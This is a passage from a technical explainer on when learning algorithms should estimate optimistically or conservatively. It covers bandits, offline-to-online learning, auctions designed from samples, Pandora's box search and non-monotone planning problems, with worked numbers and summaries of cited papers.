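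When the options differ clearly, optimism does much better than that. If option i is worse than the best by Δ, the optimistic rule picks it only while 2b(i) ≥ Δ, so at most about 4c/Δ² times. Each pick adds Δ to the regret, so the option adds about 4c/Δ in total. Since c grows like ln T, so does the regret. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that no reasonable rule can do better than logarithmic growth.

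Optimism is unnecessary when the feedback does not depend on the choice. With full feedback, a bidder learns equally fast whatever it bids, so using the estimate as it stands works as long as the distribution is stable. If the distribution changes, this rule can fail badly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far, and predicts 0 when there is a tie. If the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, every prediction is wrong, although always predicting 0 would be right half the time.

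Playing one option sometimes gives information about others, as when neighbouring prices have similar demand, but this is not usually enough to make the plain rule work. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that, on almost all problems in which the payoff is linear in the option's features or similar options have similar payoffs, the rule's regret grows in proportion to T for some amount of starting data. The plain rule can succeed if each round brings a different customer or context and these vary enough, because the variation then provides the exploration.

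### Lean down when the data are fixed

A retailer who must set one price for a whole season from last year's records gains nothing from choosing a price with a wide interval. Sales during the season will narrow the interval too late to change the price, so the bound of 2b(chosen) stays as large as it was on the first day.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that for any loss below 0.3 and any dataset of at least 500 records, there is a problem with only two options on which the plain rule loses at least that much on average. A larger dataset does not rule this out, because the worse option can be so rare in the data that its average still depends on a few lucky results.

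Their alternative is the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule, which subtracts from each average a penalty that shrinks with the number of trials. Its guarantee depends on how often the best option appears in the data. If the best option makes up at least a share 1/C of N records, the expected loss is at most of order

√(C ln(2NK) / N),

where K is the number of options. Nothing in the formula requires the other options to be common. In the example above, if A is the best option, C is about 1 and the ten trials of B do not matter.

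The conservative rule is not always the best way to use old records, even those of someone who chose well. If the best option makes up more than half of the data, one can simply pick the most common option and ignore the payoffs. When the best option's share is two thirds and there are 100 records, the expected loss of this method is at most 0.003 by Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula, while the LCB bound is about 0.3 even with its constant left out. If the best option's share is below one half, the most common option can be a bad one no matter how many records there are. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty size achieves the best rate in both situations, so a decision-maker has to judge how good the earlier decisions were.

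Caution can also be partial. Buckman and colleagues multiply the penalty by a number α between 0 (the plain rule) and 1 (full caution). If we ignore the possibility of settling for a near-best option, their bound is (1 + α) times the width at the best option plus (1 − α) times the largest width anywhere. With the widths of A and B, and A as the best option, the bound falls from 0.48 at α = 0 to 0.26 at α = 0.5 and 0.03 at α = 1. If every width is the same, α has no effect.

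A cruder form of caution keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. Buckman and colleagues show that this amounts to using an uninformative width. Unlike the LCB rule, it may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

### Caution is not always better

The standard worst-case test does not favour caution. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study rules that add α/√n to each option's average, where n is the option's number of trials and α may be positive, negative or zero. They prove that, for a range of α that includes all three rules above, the largest possible expected loss is of order 1/√(the smallest n), up to logarithmic factors. No rule can improve on this by more than such factors, because in the worst case the least-tested option matters.

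The rules do differ on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues bound each of them separately:

- The conservative rule does well if the data cover at least one good option.
- The optimistic rule does well if there is a good option and the data cover everything worse than it.
- The plain rule needs both conditions for its bound to be small.

If a company has tested only its bad ideas, the optimistic rule correctly chooses something untested, while the conservative rule stays with the best of the bad ideas. In simulations with 100 options, Xiao and colleagues found that the optimistic rule performed best when the data contained few trials of the best option and the other options were tested uniformly. The conservative rule performed best when the data contained many trials of the best or the tenth-best option.

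They do give a reason to expect the second situation more often. Suppose a random subset of the options is well tested and the rest have one trial each. With ten options, five well tested, the conservative rule has the better bound with probability at least 99.6%. With two options, the probability is only 50%. These probabilities compare upper bounds rather than actual losses, but their simulations show the same trend as the number of options grows. Real records do not come from random testing. Past managers usually repeated what worked, which favours caution even more, but records from a failed pilot project would favour optimism.

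Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem, because any rule that does very well on one problem does arbitrarily worse, relative to what is possible, on another. They can justify caution only by using a different criterion, which gives a rule's loss less weight on problems where the value of the best option is harder to estimate. Under that criterion, the conservative rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the plain and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. The criterion is sensible for someone who wants good records to lead to good decisions, but someone who mainly fears missing an untested opportunity has no reason to accept it.

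### Which norm to use when options share features

The number of options can be huge when each is a combination of features, such as an advertisement with a certain size, position and audience. A common assumption is that the average payoff is a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights. Each record then helps estimate the payoff of every option that shares a feature with it. The decision-maker estimates the weights by least squares and leans down by assigning each policy its lowest payoff under any plausible set of weights.

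The result depends on the shape of the plausible set. Li and colleagues first rescale the weights by how well the data cover each direction. They then compare a family of sets, including a ball that limits the total squared error and a box that limits the error in each coordinate separately (the sup norm, or ℓ∞). When every option has its own feature, the box gives the ordinary LCB rule.

Let v be the vector that describes how much the best policy relies on each rescaled direction, and let n be the number of records. Apart from a shared factor of √(8 ln(d/δ)/n), the loss with the box is at most the sum of the absolute entries of v, and the loss with the ball is at most √d times the length of v. The bound for the ball is always at least as large as the bound for the box. Suppose d is 100 and v has length 1. If v points along one coordinate, the bounds are 1 for the box and 10 for the ball.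 If v is spread evenly over all 100 coordinates, both are 10.

Li and colleagues prove that the box is the only set in their family that is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, for every class of problems they consider. They therefore recommend it when nothing else is known about the problem. One weakness they discuss is that rotating the coordinate system changes the box but not the ball, and can change the box's guarantee by a factor of up to √d. The box has an advantage only if the features happen to line up with what matters in the problem, and choosing a good rotation from the data remains an open problem.

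### Start from old data and keep learning

Many decision-makers start with old records and then make a series of choices. Optimism is better for a long series and caution for a short one, but they may not know how long the series will be.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, measure a rule's regret against both the best option and the old policy, which they take to choose options in the same proportions as in the records. With 10,000 old trials of A and 10 of B, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the conservative rule loses at most about 0.01 per round against the old policy. It can lose about 0.32 in every round against the best option, since it may never try B. The optimistic rule can lose about 0.32 in the first round against either benchmark, but its total regret over a long run of T rounds with K options grows only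 like √(KT).

Their algorithm, OTO (offline-to-online), switches between the two rules using an exploration budget. It works as follows.

1. From the old data, compute β, the average width of the options weighted by how often the old policy used them. Up to a logarithmic factor this is (√m₁ + … + √m_K)/m, where option i has mᵢ old trials and m is their total.
2. Set a benchmark equal to the highest lower limit in the old data, minus αβ. The parameter α controls how much exploration to allow.
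3. In each round, add up how far past optimistic choices have exceeded the benchmark, counting each at its lower limit, and do the same for the optimistic choice now under consideration. Add αβ for each conservative round so far and for each round still to come.
4. If the total is positive, make the optimistic choice. Otherwise make the conservative one.

When OTO knows the horizon, its exploration budget counts the safe rounds still to come, so it explores at the beginning and falls back on the conservative rule if the budget runs out. Exploring early also leaves more time to use what it finds. When the horizon is unknown, OTO assumes a short one and doubles it each time it reaches the end, so it explores in bursts.

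With high probability, OTO loses at most (1 + α)β per round against the old policy if the horizon is known, and at most (1 + 2α)β if it is unknown. Its regret bound against the best option has the same form as the optimistic rule's, plus a term of 12K ln(K/δ)/(αβ) that comes from keeping a budget. OTO behaves like the optimistic rule when α is large and becomes the conservative rule when α = 0.

These guarantees are loose at moderate sizes. Sentenac and colleagues simulate 20 options with 2,000 old trials, spread evenly over the first ten. With their settings for 2,000 rounds, β is about 0.43, so the first bound allows a loss of about 0.51 per round, even though no option in the simulation is more than 0.25 worse than the old policy. The extra term in the second bound is about 51,000, far more than anyone could lose in 2,000 rounds. The theorem describes how the losses grow, but the evidence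 that the method works at this scale comes from the simulations.

In the first simulated problem, the ten tested options are the best ones, and the conservative rule beats the optimistic one over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. In the second, an untested option yields 0.75 while the tested ones yield 0.50. The conservative rule still does better over 200 rounds, but the optimistic rule does far better over 2,000. OTO's results lie between the two rules' in every case, and it never needs to switch to the conservative rule in the 2,000-round run of the second problem.

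Sentenac and colleagues also test the rules on advertising records that the company Avazu released in 2014. The options are models that predict which advertisement a user will click. The running model chose the advertisements in the old data, and the company would like to know whether to replace it with a newer one. Six new models trained on the old data looked better than the running model on a held-out part of the same data. The best had a prediction error of 0.566, against 0.666 for the running model. On a fair sample of advertisements, the new model's error was 0.640 and the running model's was 0.394.

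The old data contain only advertisements that the running model had picked, so more of the same records would make the estimates more precise without correcting their error, and a width computed from the number of records would not cover it. Sentenac and colleagues found that deploying the model that looked best on the held-out data did worse than the online methods in every setting. When one of the new models was better, the conservative rule did better over 3,000 rounds and the optimistic rule did better over 300,000. OTO came close to the better of the two rules with α at 0.3 or 1.

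Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, extend the budget method to options that share features. In their simulations, with 20 features and 100 options, 100 old trials cover only ten inferior options. Their algorithm stays close to the conservative rule over 1,000 rounds and learns about as well as the optimistic rule over 8,000. They set α to 0.0001. One term in their regret bound grows as α shrinks and is far above 8,000 at that setting, so the support for their choice of α again comes from the simulations, each of which they ran five times. They assume that whoever collected the old data fixed the number of trials of each option in advance, which is rarely true of business records.

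Old data can also cover some features well and others hardly at all. If only k of d features remain uncertain, the problem should be about as hard as one with k features. Earlier regret bounds were still of order √(dkT), because their proofs used either a union bound over all the options or a single error allowance for all d weights. Chandak, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits*, bound the largest error over all options directly, so well-covered features add almost nothing to it. This gives regret of order k√T, which they prove is the best possible when the options fill a ball. With 100 features, 4 of them uncertain, and 10,000 rounds, the bound falls from about 2,000 to 400, ignoring logarithmic factors.

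The improvement requires a lot of old data. Coverage must be at least (d − k)T/k in each of the other directions, which in this example is 240,000 in each of 96 directions. If each trial adds at most one unit of coverage in total, that takes about 23 million old trials, or 2,300 per remaining round.

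## Turn the band into a distribution to plan with

The rules in the previous section score every option and pick the highest, which works when there are few enough options to list. A seller designing an auction for ten bidders cannot list every possible auction, because each one is a complete rule for who wins and who pays what after every possible set of bids. A person searching through boxes cannot list every search strategy either, since the choice of the next box can depend on everything found so far.

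Many of these problems have a known solution method that takes the distributions of the unknown quantities and returns the best policy. Papers call this method an oracle, but "planner" is a plainer word. The decision-maker can adjust the estimated distribution up or down and give it to the planner. For this to be safe, the adjusted distribution must be known to lie above or below the true one, and a policy planned for the adjusted distribution must behave predictably under the true one.

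### Shift the whole curve

Suppose the bidder in the running example has seen 200 rival bids, half at 0.2 and half at 0.55, which makes the DKW width 0.096. Raising the empirical CDF by 0.096 everywhere, capped at 1, gives the CDF of a distribution with lower bids, and lowering it by the same amount, with a floor at 0, gives one with higher bids.

| Probability of a rival bid of | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1 |
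|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CDF raised by 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.5 | 0.404 | 0 |
| CDF reduced by 0.096 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.5 | 0.096 |

Each shift moves probability from one end of the range to the other. The table assumes that rival bids lie between 0 and 1. Planning for low values usually needs no assumed minimum, because values cannot fall below 0, but planning for high values requires a known maximum.

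Whenever the band holds, the distribution with the reduced CDF dominates the true one, and the true one dominates the distribution with the raised CDF. Dominance requires the CDFs to be ordered at every point, so a separate confidence interval at each point would not be enough.

If the width varies along the curve, as it does in a Bernstein band, the shifted curve may not be a CDF, because it falls wherever the width grows faster than the original curve. Hu and Ghuge prove that their version of the shift never makes the curve fall.

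### Weak and strong monotonicity

A problem is weakly monotone if the best achievable payoff never falls when the distributions move in the favourable direction. The definition compares two planners, each of whom knows the distribution they face.

A planner may choose the policy that is best for an assumed distribution when the true distribution is more favourable. If the problem is strongly monotone, that policy still earns at least as much as the planner forecast.

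Posted pricing is strongly monotone because, at any fixed price, higher values mean more sales. With several bidders, an auction's revenue can fall when a bidder's value rises. *Strong Revenue (Non-)Monotonicity of Single-parameter Auctions* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a seller who offers an item to Alice for $1 and, if she declines, to Bob for $10. If the item is worth nothing to Alice and $10 to Bob, the seller earns $10. If Alice's value rises to $1, she buys and the seller earns only $1.

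The Alice-first rule is one of several best rules when Alice's value is certain to be $0 and Bob's $10, since no rule can earn more than $10. The standard auction planner returns a different one, which sells to Bob in both cases. Whether a problem is strongly monotone can therefore depend on which of the equally good policies the planner returns, and Hu and Ghuge define the property for a problem together with its planner.

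### Plan low: an auction designed from samples

Suppose a seller has one item and n bidders, whose values are independent but may have different distributions. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out the auction with the highest expected revenue. It converts each bidder's value v into a "virtual value".

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F is the CDF of that bidder's value and f is its density. The bidder with the highest virtual value wins, provided that it is not negative, and pays the lowest value with which they would still have won. If virtual values ever fall as v rises, the auction first smooths them.

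For example, if one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and another's is uniform between 0 and 2, their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If the first bidder's value is 0.9 and the second's is 1.3, their virtual values are 0.8 and 0.6. The first bidder wins and pays 0.8, the value at which its virtual value would equal the second bidder's.

The formula contains the density f, which no one can estimate accurately at every point from a sample. Rare high values are a second problem. Suppose one customer in 10,000 would pay 2,000 for an item and everyone else would pay 1. On average, a price of 1 earns 1 per customer and a price of 2,000 earns 0.20. A sample of 1,000 customers has about a 10% chance of including at least one who would pay 2,000. When it does, the plain estimate forecasts revenue of at least 2 per customer at that price, so the seller charges 2,000 and loses most of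 the possible revenue.

Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019) solve both problems in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization* by planning for a distribution that is slightly too low. They call the resulting auction the dominated empirical Myerson auction. The seller starts with m samples of each bidder's value and proceeds as follows.

1. For each bidder and each value v, find q, the share of that bidder's samples above v.
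2. Reduce q to max{0, q − √(2q(1 − q)L/m) − 4L/m}, where L = ln(2mn/δ) and δ is the allowed failure probability.
3. Run Myerson's auction on the resulting distributions.

In the example with the rare customers, n is 1, m is 1,000 and L is about 10.6 at 95% confidence. If the sample contains one customer who would pay 2,000, q falls from 0.001 to 0 at that price, so the seller ignores it. At a price of 1, the forecast share of buyers falls only from 1 to 0.958.

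The seller does not need to know which family of distributions the values come from. The best earlier methods required this knowledge even for a single bidder. Guo and colleagues explain that for one family, the seller could choose the best price under the plain estimate. For two others, the seller first had to rule out prices with too small a chance of sale, and the minimum chance was different for each. In one of those two families, revenue may never approach the optimum without such a minimum.

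### The chain of inequalities

Let D be the true distributions, E the reduced estimate and M the auction that is optimal for E. Let Rev(M, D) be the expected revenue when M runs on D, and let Opt(D) be the highest revenue possible on D. The proof also uses D₂, which the seller never sees. D₂ is D with each true share q reduced by √(8q(1 − q)L/m) + 7L/m, about twice the allowance.

With probability at least 1 − δ, D dominates E and E dominates D₂. With 10 bidders, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the reduced estimate therefore falls in the following ranges.

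| True share above v | Share in the reduced estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.434 to 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 to 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 |

The guarantee then follows in one line:

Rev(M, D) ≥ Rev(M, E) = Opt(E) ≥ Opt(D₂).

The first step is strong monotonicity, which Nikhil Devanur, Zhiyi Huang and Christos-Alexandros Psomas proved for auctions of this kind. The equality holds because M is optimal for E, and the last step is weak monotonicity. No step requires an accurate density or a separate error bound for each possible auction.

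It remains to show that Opt(D₂) is close to Opt(D). Guo and colleagues ask how many fresh samples a statistician would need to tell D from D₂. The two distributions are so similar that the answer is at least about m/n, up to logarithmic factors. But if all values lie between 0 and 1, about 1/ε² runs are enough to measure any one auction's revenue to within ε. So if m/n is well above 1/ε², no auction's revenue can differ by much more than ε between the two distributions. Otherwise, a statistician could tell them apart by running that auction about 1/ε² times, which is fewer samples than the minimum.

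The argument fails at the very top of the distribution. D₂ gives the rarest high values no probability, so a single such value would be enough to tell which distribution it came from. The proof therefore first rounds the highest values down to a cap and the lowest ones down to 0, and shows that this loses little revenue.

The table gives the number of samples the method needs per bidder, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The error ε is a fraction of the optimal revenue in the first three rows and an absolute amount in the last.

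| Type of distribution | Best earlier bound | Dominated empirical Myerson |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (the virtual value never falls as v rises) | n/ε⁴ | n/ε³ |
| Monotone hazard rate (it rises at least as fast as v) | n/ε³ | n/ε² |
| Values between 1 and H | nH/ε³ | nH/ε² |
| Values between 0 and 1 | n/ε³ | n/ε² |

With ten bidders and an error of 5%, the bound falls from 1.6 million to 80,000 for regular distributions and from 80,000 to 4,000 for monotone hazard rates. Guo and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the bounds in any of the four cases by more than logarithmic factors.

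Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers had earlier used the DKW inequality to build a low distribution to plan with. They needed about n²/ε² samples for values between 0 and 1, and their result covers only bidders who all have the same distribution. Guo and colleagues say that the narrower allowance at cumulative probabilities near 0 and 1 is crucial to their analysis.

### Where underestimating backfires

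The proof by Devanur and colleagues covers sales in which the possible sets of winners form a matroid. This means that any subset of a possible set is also possible, and that you can always add some bidder from a larger possible set to a smaller one and get another possible set. Selling k identical copies to at most k bidders meets both conditions.

Chen and colleagues show how the guarantee fails without the second condition. A seller can serve either bidder A alone or one or both of bidders B and C. Neither B nor C can be added to {A}, even though {B, C} is a larger possible set, so the possible sets are not a matroid. A's value is always 0.5. The seller estimates that B and C each have a value of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 otherwise, independently.

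Under this estimate, B and C each have a virtual value of 1 when their value is 1, and a virtual value of 0 when their value is 0.1. The optimal auction therefore serves both of them if at least one has a value of 1, and serves A otherwise. If only B has a value of 1, B pays 1 and C pays 0.1. If both have a value of 1, each pays 0.1, because each would have won with a value of 0.1. The seller forecasts revenue of about 0.605.

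Suppose B and C in fact always value the item at 1. The true distribution dominates the estimate, but the auction earns only 0.2, while charging each of them 1 would have earned the seller 2. Chen and colleagues show that the ratio of forecast to actual revenue can be arbitrarily large. They also show that, among settings where the seller can serve any subset of a possible set of winners, matroids are the only ones in which strong monotonicity always holds.

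In this example, the true distribution is far above the estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that the loss is small when the two are close. If the true distribution dominates the estimate and the gap between their CDFs is within a Bernstein-type bound, the auction earns at least the forecast minus ε. Bringing the gap within that bound takes about nk/ε² samples, times a logarithmic factor, where k is the largest possible number of winners.

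The shape of the allowance matters here too. If the seller knows only that every estimated CDF is within ε/√(nk) of the truth, the guaranteed loss is √(n/k) times larger. When the allowance varies in width, the overestimate of a bidder's contribution grows like the square root of that bidder's chance of winning. With 100 equally placed bidders and one item, each wins at most 1% of the time, so the square roots add up to at most 10. A constant width gives every bidder the full allowance, so the sum is 100.

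With this result, any sale in which the seller may leave out members of a winning set needs the same number of samples as a matroid, up to a logarithmic factor. If two bidders must win together or not at all, the number grows to about nk²/ε², which Chen and colleagues prove is necessary.

When the seller has several different items and each bidder has a separate value for each one, even weak monotonicity fails. Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny gave an example with one buyer and two items in which higher values reduce the best achievable revenue.

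### Plan high: paying to open boxes

The seller above plans with a conservative estimate because the samples are fixed and the seller commits to one auction. A searcher who faces the same boxes every day can improve the estimates, but only by opening boxes, so the argument for optimism applies.

Martin Weitzman solved the Pandora's box problem for known distributions in 1979. His solution gives each box a reservation value ρ, chosen so that the average amount by which the box's value exceeds ρ, counting any shortfall as zero, equals the cost of opening it. The searcher opens boxes in decreasing order of ρ and stops when the best value found is at least as high as the ρ of every unopened box.

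Suppose box A contains 1 or 0 with equal probability and costs 0.1 to open, and box B always contains 0.6 and costs 0.05. A's reservation value ρ solves 0.5 × (1 − ρ) = 0.1, which gives 0.8, and B's is 0.55. The searcher opens A first and opens B only if A contains 0. This earns 0.675 on average, while opening B alone earns 0.55.

A searcher who does not know the odds for A may open it twice and find nothing, which happens a quarter of the time. Under the plain estimate, A is then always empty and has a negative reservation value. The searcher never opens it again and loses 0.125 per search, or 1,250 over 10,000 searches.

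Before planning, the optimistic searcher lowers the empirical CDF of A's value by the DKW width, which is 0.96 after two observations at 95% confidence. The shifted distribution gives A a 96% chance of containing 1. A's reservation value is therefore about 0.90, and the searcher opens A again.

Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a general procedure for monotone problems. In each round, the learner builds, for every box, a distribution that dominates the true one with high probability. It runs the planner on these distributions, follows the resulting policy and records the values in the boxes it opened. If the values come from a finite list, the construction moves probability from low values to high ones. For continuous values, it lowers the empirical CDF by a constant width and puts the missing probability at the maximum, as in the last row of the first table in this section.

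To see why the regret stays limited, let D be the truth, E the shifted estimate, σ the best policy for E, and R(σ, D) the average payoff of σ under D. Then

Opt(D) − R(σ, D) ≤ Opt(E) − R(σ, D) = R(σ, E) − R(σ, D).

The inequality is weak monotonicity. The right-hand side compares the same policy under two distributions. Agarwal and colleagues bound it by multiplying the chance that σ opens each box by the error in that box's estimated distribution, summing over all boxes, and multiplying by the largest possible payoff. A badly estimated box adds to the learner's loss only when the learner opens it, and each opening reduces the error. After m openings the error is about 1/√m, and summing this over up to T openings gives at most about 2√T for each box.

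With n boxes, the total is of order n√T. For 100 boxes and 10,000 searches, n√T is 10,000, which is no better than losing one unit in every search. Hu and Ghuge prove a bound of order √(nT), up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the range of payoffs. In the same example, √(nT) is 1,000.

### A distribution that appears only in the proof

The smaller bound uses the Hellinger distance described earlier, which adds up squared errors across boxes. Hu and Ghuge first replace the constant shift with a Bernstein one. After m openings of a box, the optimistic CDF is

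max{0, F̂ − √(2γF̂(1 − F̂)) − γ}, with γ = 4λ/m and λ = ln(2nT²/δ).

They assume that a box the learner has never opened is certain to contain the maximum value.

This estimate puts all its probability on the values the learner has seen, plus the maximum. A continuous true distribution gives those points no probability, so the Hellinger distance between the two distributions is as large as possible, no matter how many boxes the learner has opened.

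Hu and Ghuge solve this problem with a third distribution, U, which is the true CDF shifted with γ = 9λ/m. With high probability, U dominates the optimistic estimate E, which in turn dominates the true distribution D. The factor 9 covers both the sampling error, which counts as a shift with γ = λ/m, and the deliberate shift with γ = 4λ/m, because the square roots of the γ values add and (1 + 2)² = 9. Since U is a smooth distortion of D, with some extra probability at the maximum, its squared Hellinger distance from D shrinks roughly like 1/m.

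The chain of inequalities now has one more step:

Opt(D) − R(σ, D) ≤ R(σ, E) − R(σ, D) ≤ R(σ, U) − R(σ, D).

The new step needs strong monotonicity because it applies σ, the best policy for E, to the more favourable U. The remaining difference is small because U is close to D. The squared errors for one box add up to about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or ln T, apart from further logarithmic factors. The total for all n boxes is about n ln T, which averages (n ln T)/T per round. Taking the square root and summing over T rounds gives regret of about √(nT ln T).

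For Pandora's box, the bound also contains the factor C + U₀, where C is the cost of opening every box and U₀ is the highest possible value. With 100 boxes that each cost 0.1 to open and values up to 1, this factor is 11. In 2025, Junyan Liu and colleagues published an analysis specific to Pandora's box that removes C.

No method can improve on √(nT) regret by more than logarithmic factors for strongly monotone problems in general. Hu and Ghuge derive this from the auction results. If a learner had smaller regret, a seller could run it on T samples, pick one of its T policies at random and get a good auction from fewer samples than Guo and colleagues prove are necessary.

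Weak monotonicity alone does not support the new step. Hu and Ghuge construct a problem in which one policy always earns 1, and each other policy earns 1 only if a new value is on its fixed list. Under the estimated distribution, a policy that lists every observed value also always earns 1, so an exact planner may choose it. If the true distribution is continuous, that policy earns nothing, and the learner loses 1 in every round compared with the policy that always earns 1.

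The counterexample relies on payoffs that jump up and down at every observed value. If the payoff's total rise and fall in each unknown is bounded by a constant, Hu and Ghuge prove regret of order n^(3/4)√T for weakly monotone problems without the stronger condition. They also show that their algorithm cannot do better in general. With 100 boxes and 10,000 rounds, the rate gives about 3,200.

Many planners find only approximate solutions because exact ones take too long to compute. The same regret rate then holds against the planner's own guarantee, if its policies do at least as well as forecast when the distributions are more favourable than the ones it planned with. In the knapsack problem, a planner that fixes the order of items in advance meets this condition, since every item that fits when sizes are large also fits when they are small.

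### What a constant-width shift can cost

The DKW band is a valid basis for Agarwal and colleagues' shift, and it is narrower than the Bernstein band over most of the curve. Hu and Ghuge show that using it can still waste almost every round. In their example, n offers arrive in a fixed order, and the learner may accept one and must then stop. The first offer is uniform between 0 and 1. Each of the others averages 1/(16n + 1), although in principle it could be as high as 1. Taking the first offer earns 0.5 on average.

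Suppose n is 100 and the learner plays about 10,000 rounds. With the confidence level in Hu and Ghuge's proof, the width is still about 0.045 after 10,000 observations of an offer. For each of the 99 later offers, the shift moves that much probability to the maximum value of 1. The planner therefore calculates a 99% chance that at least one of them will be worth 1, and rejects any first offer below about 0.99. The learner earns at most about 0.07 per round and loses at least 0.42.

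The band always encloses every true CDF, and no curve is off by more than a few percentage points. But the planner can combine the errors. The n − 1 small probabilities add up to about n/√m, which stays above 1 until the learner has seen each offer about n² times. Hu and Ghuge prove a total loss of at least n²/16 when T is about n², so the regret is at least of order n√T. No analysis of this algorithm can therefore give a bound of order √(nT).

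The Bernstein shift puts only about 1/m at the maximum, so the probabilities add up to about n/m over the n offers, and the learner needs about n observations of each offer instead of n². But the logarithmic factor is large. With 100 offers, 10,000 rounds and the settings in Hu and Ghuge's theorem, the Bernstein shift puts 0.013 at the maximum even after 10,000 observations. The planner therefore computes a 73% chance that some later offer will be worth 1. The Bernstein shift is clearly better when n is large, but at this size it also rejects most first offers.

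### How the shifts perform in simulations

Hu and Ghuge compared their algorithm with the one by Agarwal and colleagues, and with a learner that gives the planner the plain empirical distribution. They tuned neither optimistic method. The table shows the regret of the Bernstein shift relative to the earlier algorithm at the end of some of their runs.

| Problem | n | Rounds | Regret with the Bernstein shift | Lowest regret of the three |
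|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept one offer, four possible values | 500 | 320,000 | 46% lower | Bernstein |
| Accept up to five offers, four possible values | 500 | 320,000 | 89% lower | Bernstein |
| Pandora's box, four possible values | 500 | 640,000 | 72% lower | Bernstein |
| Accept one offer, one uniform and the rest tiny | 100 | 16,000 | 27% lower | Plain |
| Accept one offer, all uniform | 50 | 1,000 | 16% higher | Plain |
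| Accept up to five offers, all uniform | 50 | 1,000 | 45% higher | Plain |
| Pandora's box, all uniform | 50 | 1,000 | 28% higher | Plain |

The fourth row uses the family of distributions from the counterexample. The 27% gain is real but far smaller than a factor of √n, which fits the calculation above.

The plain estimate had the lowest average regret in every continuous test of Pandora's box and did better than both optimistic methods on the continuous offers. Hu and Ghuge suggest that this may reflect the distributions they chose. The length of the runs may also matter. With 50 boxes, 1,000 rounds and the settings in their theorem, the Bernstein shift puts all of a box's probability on the maximum value until the learner has opened it about 100 times. The learner therefore spends a large part of the run testing boxes that it would already have dismissed using the plain estimate.

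On the problems with a few possible values and long runs, the plain estimate did worse than the Bernstein shift. In one of these tests, finding the five best of 500 options, the plain estimate was ahead early on but fell behind later. This matches the previous section, where optimism helped only if enough rounds remained to use what the learner found. A searcher with a short horizon can reasonably use a smaller allowance than the theorem requires, but loses the guarantee by doing so.

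### When neither direction is favourable

Some problems are not even weakly monotone. An airline that accepts group bookings pays fewer refunds when more people arrive, but pays more compensation when the flight is over capacity. A loss-averse person may regret a high early offer because it makes every later one look worse. In such cases, no single shift of the CDF is optimistic.

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Harada, Kawase and Sumita, 2026) gives a small example in which three tests each return 1 or 0, and a tester pays for each test until the majority is certain. If the first two results match, the third test is unnecessary, so the tester hopes the second result will match the first, whether that was 1 or 0.

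Suppose each test costs 1, the first is a fair coin, and the second gives 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Whatever that probability is, the first two results differ half the time and require a third test, so the average cost is 2.5. If we could choose the probability after seeing the first result, we would minimize the cost by picking 0.6 after a 1 and 0.4 after a 0. The results would then match 60% of the time, giving a forecast cost of 2.4. No fixed probability gives this forecast, but it is a valid optimistic one because the true cost cannot be lower.

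Harada and colleagues apply this idea at every step of a plan. Their algorithm works backwards from the end. Whenever the policy is about to observe an unknown quantity, the algorithm replaces the expected future payoff with the highest value possible under any distribution in the confidence set. This set contains every distribution that gives each interval a probability within a Bernstein-type margin of its observed share. Different points in the plan may use different distributions.

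The regret depends on how complicated the future payoff is as a function of the newly observed value. The values at which the payoff exceeds a given threshold always form one interval if the payoff rises steadily or has a single peak, but they can form two if it falls and then rises. Let sᵢ be the largest number of intervals needed for quantity i, and let kᵢ be the number of values the quantity can take. Harada and colleagues prove that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret is of order √(ST) up to logarithmic factors, where S = Σᵢ min(sᵢ, kᵢ).

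Each sᵢ is 1 for the majority problem and 2 for the loss-averse searcher, so both have regret of order √(nT), the same as for strongly monotone problems. An extension of the theorem gives the same rate for overbooking. The mismatch cost of an inventory order has no favourable direction, but it would also count as one interval because the payoff peaks where demand equals the order. Harada and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √(ST) by more than logarithmic factors.

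The proof uses the variance of the forecast instead of adding up worst-case errors. The error at each step is at most about √(sᵢ × variance/N), plus a smaller term, where N is the number of earlier observations. The forecast payoff always lies between 0 and 1, so the variances along one run of the policy add up to at most 1 on average, no matter how many quantities the policy observes. This is why the regret grows with √n instead of n.

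If a problem is monotone and has finitely many possible values, the algorithm runs an ordinary planner only once per round, on a single shifted distribution. Without monotonicity, it must solve an optimisation problem at every point of the plan, and the number of such points can grow exponentially with n. Some problems have enough structure to avoid this growth. For majority votes and similar threshold rules, the algorithm of Harada and colleagues takes only about n² steps per round.

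## Meet a spending or safety limit while learning

Every rule so far is designed for a single goal, such as profit or revenue. Many decision-makers must also stay within a limit that depends on unknown quantities. An advertiser has a daily budget, a doctor must keep side effects at a tolerable level, and a platform may owe each supplier a minimum income. The learner then has to estimate both the payoff and the quantity the limit restricts, and choose whether each estimate should be optimistic or conservative.

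### Lean the payoff and the cost separately

Suppose the bidder in the running example may spend at most 0.11 per auction on average. A bid of 0.2, which spends 0.10 on average, is within the limit, and a bid of 0.55 is far over it. With the same error allowance of 0.1 as before, the bidder knows only that a bid of 0.2 spends between 0.08 and 0.12 on average.

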